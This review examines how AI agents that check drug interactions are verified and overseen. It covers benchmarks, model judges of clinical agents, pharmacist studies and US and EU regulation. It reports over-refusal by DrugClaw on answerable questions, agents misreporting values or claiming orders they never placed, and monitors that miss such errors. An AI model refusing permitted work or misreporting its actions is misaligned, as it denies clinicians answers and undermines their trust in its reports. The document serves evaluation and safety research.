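For 917 of the DrugAudit questions, the correct answer is that the database has no data. A system earns full credit on these questions if it declines to answer and cites nothing. DrugClaw scored at least 0.96 on them in both modes, while the best of the other systems scored 0.67. Rewarding such refusals is useful because a test that gives them no credit encourages inventions like Biomni's.

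But DrugClaw also refused many questions that had an answer. It refused 41% of all questions in linear mode and 48% in graph mode, although only 24% had no data. Wang and colleagues report that 91% and 97% of refusals were correct, but these figures again exclude refusals without a readable verdict. Even if DrugClaw had refused all 917 questions without data, only 59% of its refusals in linear mode and 50% in graph mode would have been correct.

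In the EGFR example, DrugClaw received credit for answering "I don't know", but a doctor reading that answer would not learn whether the database had no record or the lookup had failed. A status declaration could make this clear.

### A checker that looks for its own evidence

A checker can also search for evidence itself instead of relying on what the agent retrieved. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes a checker that can search a fixed medical knowledge base up to four times. It is one of several specialised models used to train MedGuard, a system for judging medical answers.

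The developers first trained the model on examples of searches by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1.1 points, a wrong one lost 0.15 and an answer in an invalid format lost 0.75. Making at least one search earned another 0.1 points, and each failed tool call deducted 0.05, up to a total of 0.2. Other developers have penalized models for searching, but this reward adds points for the first search even if the model could have answered correctly without it. The model gets no direct reward for reading the evidence correctly.

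The table shows the checker's accuracy before and after training at three model sizes. In MedHallu, the checker decides whether an answer contains a serious error. In MedHALT-NOTA, it picks the correct option or "none of the above".

| Parameters | MedHallu, before | MedHallu, after | MedHALT-NOTA, before | MedHALT-NOTA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.2% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| 9 billion | 52.3% | 69.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
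| 27 billion | 58.6% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 74.3% |

Before training, the smallest model searched for evidence on only 39 of the 706 MedHallu answers. It rejected one correct answer on the grounds that it had retrieved no supporting evidence, although it had not searched for any. After training, all three models searched every time.

Accuracy rose on questions where the untrained models had not searched, which suggests that retrieval helped. It also rose on questions where they had searched, so the trained models probably also wrote better queries or read the results better. In one case, a broad search about a rheumatic disease returned only general statements about its course. The trained checker searched again and found a five-year study of 176 patients that supported the answer.

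Developers trained one version of the checker only on examples from a workflow with separate steps for searching, checking and answering. It reached 71.1% accuracy on MedHallu but only 52.6% on MedHALT-NOTA, because it often attempted a fifth search instead of answering. When it gave a valid answer, it was right 70.0% of the time, which implies that about a quarter of its runs produced no valid answer. A version also trained on ordinary search examples scored 69.1%. Software that enforces a search limit should therefore return "not verified" when the checker reaches that limit.

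The developers also checked separately whether a cited source existed and whether it supported the conclusion. Code could match at least 99.7% of the trained checkers' references to a retrieved record. But three language models that reviewed the checkers' conclusions judged only 60% to 75% of them consistent with the evidence and sufficiently supported by it.

The combined MedGuard model remained weak on drug interactions. Its largest version scored an F1 of 59.1 out of 100 on them, only about two points better than Claude Fable 5. Its developers had also labelled every recorded interaction in their synthetic training data as unsafe, including minor ones. A model that learned this rule would flag interactions that need no action.

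### Testing whether model judges catch unsafe actions

Ghafouri tested model judges by planting errors in the work of clinical agents. In a simulated patient-record system, the agents carried out tasks such as checking a potassium level and ordering a replacement dose. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, some of them scripted, and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

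A judge that flags everything would catch every error, so Ghafouri measured the difference between two rates:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A perfect judge would score 1, and a judge that flagged both kinds equally often would score 0. The table shows how the average score depended on what the judges could see. Each row adds to the information in the row above.

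| What the judges saw | Δ, error left the answer unchanged | Δ, error changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and they flagged more than half of the correct ones. Showing them the record system's replies reduced false alarms the most. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made misreported values harder to catch, perhaps because the judges accepted the agent's explanation. A judge checking answers about drug interactions should likewise see the data the database returned, and may do better without the agent's reasoning.

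Ghafouri also compared the judges with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record.

| Planted error | Runs | Caught by rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
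| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the errors. The rules missed every wrong code, but the judges caught them all. The judges missed most of the misreported values. There is no matching false-alarm rate for the 97%, because Ghafouri kept only correct runs that had passed the rule-based checker, which excluded any false alarms from that checker.

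Misreported values are the error most like changing the severity rating in an answer about a drug interaction. In nine of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge wrote that the value contradicted the record but still labeled the run safe. Code that compares the rating in the answer with the rating in the payload would not make this mistake.

Medical training did not make a judge more reliable. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. The experiment did not include drug interactions, and real errors may be less clear-cut than planted ones.

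As with interaction alerts, false alarms outnumber correct ones if errors are rare. Only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, rising to 63% if 5% were faulty.

### How errors combine along the chain

The reliability of an answer depends on every step that leads to it. The success rates below are invented.

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent sends the right query | 98% |
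| The database returns a correct entry | 97% |
| The model reads the entry correctly | 95% |
| The answer states the right conclusion | 97% |

If the errors are independent, all four steps succeed in

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.876

or about 88% of cases. The result is also exact without independence if each rate counts only cases in which the earlier steps succeeded.

If the rates come from separate tests, the true figure could be between 87% and 95%. It would be 87% if no two errors fell on the same case, because the error rates would add up (2 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 13%), and 95% if all the errors fell on the same difficult cases, such as drugs with unusual names. The chain is therefore more reliable when steps fail on the same cases than multiplying their success rates suggests.

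Shared errors have the opposite effect on a later check. In the independent example, 876 of 1,000 answers are right and 124 are wrong, including 30 based on an incorrect database entry.

| Check on the finished answers | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 124 |
| One check that catches 80% of all wrong answers | 99 | 25 |
| One check that catches 80%, but none based on an incorrect entry | 75 | 49 |
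| Two independent checks that each catch 80% | 119 | 5 |
| Two checks that miss the same answers | 99 | 25 |

If the single 80% check also flagged 5% of the right answers, it would hold back 143 answers in total, 44 of them right. About 97% of the remaining answers would be correct, up from 88%, but someone would have to deal with the one answer in seven that was held back.

A majority of Ghafouri's six judges (at least four) flagged 87% of the faulty runs. The figure would have been about 95% if the judges had made their errors independently, but they tended to miss the same faults. Adding the rule-based checker helped more than adding further judges would have, because the checker failed on different cases.

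A grounding check, like a repeated lookup, cannot expose an incorrect entry, because it compares the answer with the entry that caused the error.

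## Clinical review, deployment and regulation

A pharmacist who knows the patient can catch errors that a grounding check misses, including an incorrect database entry. But the pharmacist may have only a few minutes to review a long list of medicines, and the answer may already look finished. The studies below measure how well people and models review medicines, though none used an agent that queries an interaction database.

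### Pharmacists with and without a model

For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues gave six pharmacists in Singapore invented patient cases to review. The 40 cases covered 16 specialties and contained 91 prescribing errors adapted from hospital reports, such as wrong doses and dangerous interactions. A panel of experienced pharmacists and doctors judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

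Each pharmacist reviewed seven or eight cases alone and a different seven or eight with the model's notes attached, in random order and at least a day apart. They had 90 minutes for each set, or about 12 minutes per case. A response counted as correct only if it identified the problem, proposed an acceptable action and posed no significant risk to the patient.

The researchers had first tested five models with and without access to the hospital's drug monographs and dosing guidelines. Retrieving these documents helped every model except the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 51% without them and 49% with them. The pharmacists therefore worked with a model that answered without retrieving documents, although the paper's abstract could give the impression that it did.

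| Errors handled correctly | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46% | 61% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | about 44% | 66% |
| Dosing errors | 52% | 43% |

Even the best arm missed or mishandled about four in ten errors. The 15-point gain could also be due to chance (p = 0.38 across the three arms, including the model alone), because six pharmacists completed only about 45 case reviews in each arm. The extra detections did not come with more false alarms. About 43% of the problems that pharmacists reported with the model's help were not on the panel's list, compared with 48% when they worked alone.

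The drop in the number of dosing errors caught is a warning sign, though it is based on few cases. Ong and colleagues note that the model had not learned from carefully selected or up-to-date dosing guidelines, and they compare the result with a study in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. A pharmacist who would have spotted a wrong dose when working alone may miss it if the model's notes don't mention it.

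### Correct facts and unsuitable advice

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model read each patient's coded medical history, listed any problems with the medicines and proposed what to do. It had no access to the BNF or any other reference. An expert clinician then marked its output.

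| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinician found a problem | 206 |
| Model also flagged the patient | 206 (100%) |
| Model identified all the problems correctly | 121 (59%) |
| Model also proposed the correct action | 71 (34%) |
| Clinician found no problem | 71 |
| Model also found none | 59 (83%) |

The model's output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 who needed no change. Among patients with a problem, it was fully correct for only about one in three. The researchers deliberately included many high-risk patients, so these rates would differ in an ordinary clinic.

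Only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual errors. For example, the model claimed in separate cases that Monomil XL, a heart medicine, contained a blood thinner or an opioid. Looking up the product would have prevented this. Most of the other failures involved correct facts and unsuitable advice:

- The model recognised that a patient's painkiller interacted with methotrexate and advised withholding the methotrexate. Stopping it could have brought back a serious illness, so the clinician would have asked a specialist first.
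- A patient took ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg to reach a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model treated the second prescription as a duplicate and advised stopping it.
- An 80-year-old woman with advanced illness and frailty had stopped several heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them.

An interaction database would not have corrected any of these three answers. But the study's design may have contributed to such failures. The records contained no doctors' notes. The prompt also ruled out answers that only referred the patient to a specialist, which may have encouraged the methotrexate error.

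A clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had followed the model's advice without review. One could have caused severe harm, because the model advised stopping verapamil immediately without accounting for the patient's use of it to control their heart rate.

### Katana AI, ChatGPT and pharmacists

In *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients*, Sivakumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected the medication charts of 39 surgical patients, with 293 medicines in total. They used the BNF to check the drug interactions identified by pharmacists, ChatGPT and Katana AI, a language model built for healthcare.

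Katana AI reported 125 drug interactions, of which 117 (93.6%) were correct. Pharmacists were correct on 85.9% of the interactions they reported, and ChatGPT did substantially worse than either. A review took Katana AI 32 seconds on average and pharmacists almost four minutes.

The 93.6% is the share of Katana AI's warnings that were correct, so it does not show how many interactions the model missed. A reviewer that reported only the three most obvious interactions on a ward could score 100%. The BNF was also the only reference, and another database might have classified some of the warnings differently. The time saved would be smaller in practice if a pharmacist still had to check each warning.

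### Alerts that doctors override

Conventional hospital software already warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and doctors often dismiss the warnings. *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs*, by De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, cites earlier studies with override rates between 43.7% and 97%. An override may be correct, for example when the doctor knows that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Alert fatigue sets in when doctors see so many irrelevant warnings that they begin to dismiss the important ones too.

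A system's benefit therefore depends on how doctors respond as well as on its sensitivity:

share of real interactions acted on = sensitivity × (1 − share of correct alerts overridden)

The figures below are invented.

| System | Sensitivity | Correct alerts overridden | Interactions acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns often | 98% | 60% | 39% |
| Warns sparingly | 90% | 20% | 72% |

The second system misses five times as many interactions but protects more patients. False alarms easily outnumber correct alerts on a long medication list, so an agent that forwards every minor database entry could protect fewer patients, as the first system does.

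A language model may also reduce unnecessary alerts. De Vito and colleagues built HELIOT, which reads clinical notes about a patient's past reactions to medicines. If the notes show that a patient with a recorded allergy has since tolerated a related drug, HELIOT can show an alert that doesn't interrupt the doctor, or no alert. In a test on 1,000 invented cases, it would have interrupted the doctor about half as often as a traditional system. The cases covered allergies and other adverse reactions, not interactions, and the test did not measure whether doctors took the remaining alerts more seriously.

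### Reviewers who trust the software too much

Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the software gave no warning. A false "no interaction" result can cause the second kind of error.

The NHS study contains signs of this. The clinician saw the model's output while judging each patient and found no problems in the 59 patients the model had cleared. But when the researchers reran the model, it flagged initially cleared patients about 37% of the time. The 100% sensitivity may therefore partly reflect the clinician's deference to the model.

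Normand and colleagues tried to measure how much seeing the model's output first increased the clinician's agreement with it. Based on how often the model agreed with itself, they calculated that the clinician should have agreed with it on at most 87.8% of patients. The clinician agreed on 95.7%, so they estimated the effect at 7.9 percentage points or more.

A clinician can agree with a model's runs more often than those runs agree with each other, so the rate of disagreement between runs is not strictly a minimum for disagreement with a clinician. Suppose the model flags a patient in 80% of runs. Two runs then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an independent clinician who is sure there is a problem agrees with 80% of the runs.

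None of these studies tested whether a "verified" label or a citation makes reviewers check less. Either could help a doctor find the database entry quickly or discourage them from opening it. The expert ratings of ATHENA-R1 suggest that a visible record can impress people more than the content justifies. A proper experiment would show reviewers the same answers with and without the label, include some wrong answers, and record how often reviewers opened the entry and caught the errors.

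Overreliance matters most when the lookup improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose 12% of answers from memory are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Doctors then act on a wrong answer in 4.8% of cases. If a lookup reduces the error rate to 5%, the labelled system is safer as long as reviewers catch more than 4% of the remaining errors. If it reduces the error rate only to 10%, they have to catch more than 52%.

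### Products already in use

First Databank now sells access to its drug data through MedProof MCP, an MCP server that AI agents can query. *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge* (Pennic, 2026) reported in April that the server was generally available and repeated the claim that it virtually eliminates the risk of an AI inventing an interaction or a dose. However, an agent may still fail to query the server, or may misreport a correct entry that the server supplies.

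One early customer is Artera, whose software handles communication with more than 100 million patients and connects to the major hospital record systems. First Databank also plans a product called Script Agent, which will listen to a consultation and turn the conversation into a structured prescription in the patient's record, according to HLTH's *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge* (2026).

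Neither account describes how clinicians will review these agents' output. A doctor using Script Agent would need to see the words that led to the prescription as well as any interaction warnings, because if the software gets a spoken drug name wrong, it will check the wrong drug for interactions, even if the check itself works properly.

Doximity, which provides AI tools for clinicians, has released a tool that verifies doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes research by the company in which the tool outperformed general-purpose models. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Doximity has an interest in the result.

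Pennic (2026), in *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that paying users of Claude can now connect their official medical records. This could spare patients from typing their medicines from memory, but a medical record does not contain a drug interaction database, and none of these reports describes a consumer assistant that queries one.

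Evidence from routine care is scarce for medical agents in general. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies, most of which relied on public benchmarks, simulations, past records or small expert panels. Normand and colleagues cite a rare large trial of 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a GPT-4o-based safety check made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the slight difference in patient-reported outcomes was not statistically significant.

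### What US rules require

In the United States, the main question is whether an interaction checker is a medical device. A law passed in 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA issued new final guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
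2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, drug labels or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA lists drug interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software, provided they also meet the fourth criterion. The warnings can draw on current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. A checker that also measured the QT interval from a heart tracing before assessing a drug would fail the first criterion and could lose its exemption. Reading a cardiologist's written report of the same tracing would not by itself disqualify it.

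The fourth criterion bears most directly on tool-verified answers. The table applies the FDA's recommendations to an interaction checker, with invented examples.

| The FDA recommends that developers provide | What an interaction checker could show |
|---|---|
| The intended users and patients | "For prescribers treating adult outpatients" |
| The information the software needs | The medication list after name resolution, such as "Coumadin (warfarin)" |
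| The sources, identified by date or version | The database, its edition and the full entry |
| How the software works and how it performed in studies | A note that a language model writes the answer, with its rates of missed interactions and false alarms |
| Missing or unexpected information | "Simvastatn not recognised" or "kidney function not available" |

The FDA also warns against overwhelming the user and suggests putting the most relevant information first, with further details available. A log of 28 tool calls would not be enough if the doctor could not find the entry supporting the recommendation.

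The FDA gives the example of a program that ranks depression treatments using published studies. It counts as a medical device because it doesn't give doctors the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. An agent that displayed "verified: major interaction" without the database entry would have a similar weakness.

The FDA's guidance is not legally binding. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a product could meet it even if busy doctors never opened an entry. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design works, but the exemption does not require them to measure how often doctors check.

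### Urgent decisions and patients

The exemption does not cover software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, a doctor deciding whether a stroke patient on enoxaparin can receive alteplase has little time to read a monograph. A checker intended for that decision would probably count as a device, even if the same software were exempt in an outpatient clinic.

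National Law Review explains that the January guidance removed most of the language that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion. The FDA kept the restriction under the fourth criterion, so the change makes little practical difference to an emergency interaction checker.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers also meets the definition of a device. A consumer assistant that advises a patient whether to combine two drugs, for example, cannot rely on the exemption for professionals, however clearly it cites its source. The FDA doesn't necessarily have to approve such software before sale, because it chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products.

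The rules for generative AI medical devices may change. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of these devices and monitor them after release. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed framework as having two dimensions: how independently a device acts and how serious an error's consequences would be. The Chamber supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

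The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for checking these products. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best placed to evaluate their tools. A doctor can check an answer against a database entry but cannot measure how often the agent skips a lookup.

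### EU device law

EU law has no equivalent exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Snitem case that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses can be a medical device. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally belongs in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess products in all three classes before sale.

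The EU's AI Act will add requirements for many of these products, though its rules for AI in medical devices do not yet apply. Developers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias.

### Validating an agent before use

Device rules leave open how a hospital should test a whole agent, including its tool calls. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a framework for agents in drug development and clinical trials. They based it on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. It has four stages:

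1. Define what the agent is for, what it must not do and how risky it is.
2. Set up basic controls, such as limited tool permissions, approved sources and complete logs.
3. Test its behaviour, including its plans, tool calls and retrieved evidence, and whether people can intervene.
4. Document the results and define which changes require new tests.

The risk score is

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient

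where A runs from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information to 10 for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, with higher values for actions that are hard to undo or explain. The patient multiplier is 3 for direct patient care. The table applies the formula to three kinds of drug agent, assuming that their actions are easy to reverse and fully transparent.

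| Agent | A | R | Category by score | Final category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves an interaction entry | 1 | 3 | Low | Very high |
| Recommends whether to combine two drugs | 5 | 15 | High | Very high |
| Carries out pre-approved prescription changes | 7 | 21 | Very high | Critical |

The final category is higher because the framework sets a minimum for anything that directly affects patient care. This prevents a hospital from underestimating a simple tool, but it also puts a plain lookup in the same category as a treatment recommendation. Burugupalli and colleagues describe the multipliers as illustrative, and organisations can adjust them.

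A doctor's approval does not lower the initial score. The framework treats approval as a control that must be tested separately. The score also depends on what the agent could do if its controls failed, so an agent meant only to give advice scores higher if its login allows it to write prescriptions.

The researchers applied VITAL to four tasks in clinical development, such as choosing trial sites, but not to checking drug interactions. These examples show how to use the framework, but not whether it prevents errors or whether two hospitals would give the same agent the same score.

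According to the framework by Burugupalli and colleagues, human oversight works only if reviewers have enough information, authority and time to prevent harm. This test would still suit an interaction checker. A pharmacist who sees only the final list of interactions cannot tell that the agent never checked ibuprofen with lisinopril. A hospital could remove that query from some test runs and count how often pharmacists notice, first with only the final answer and then with a list of every pair and its status.
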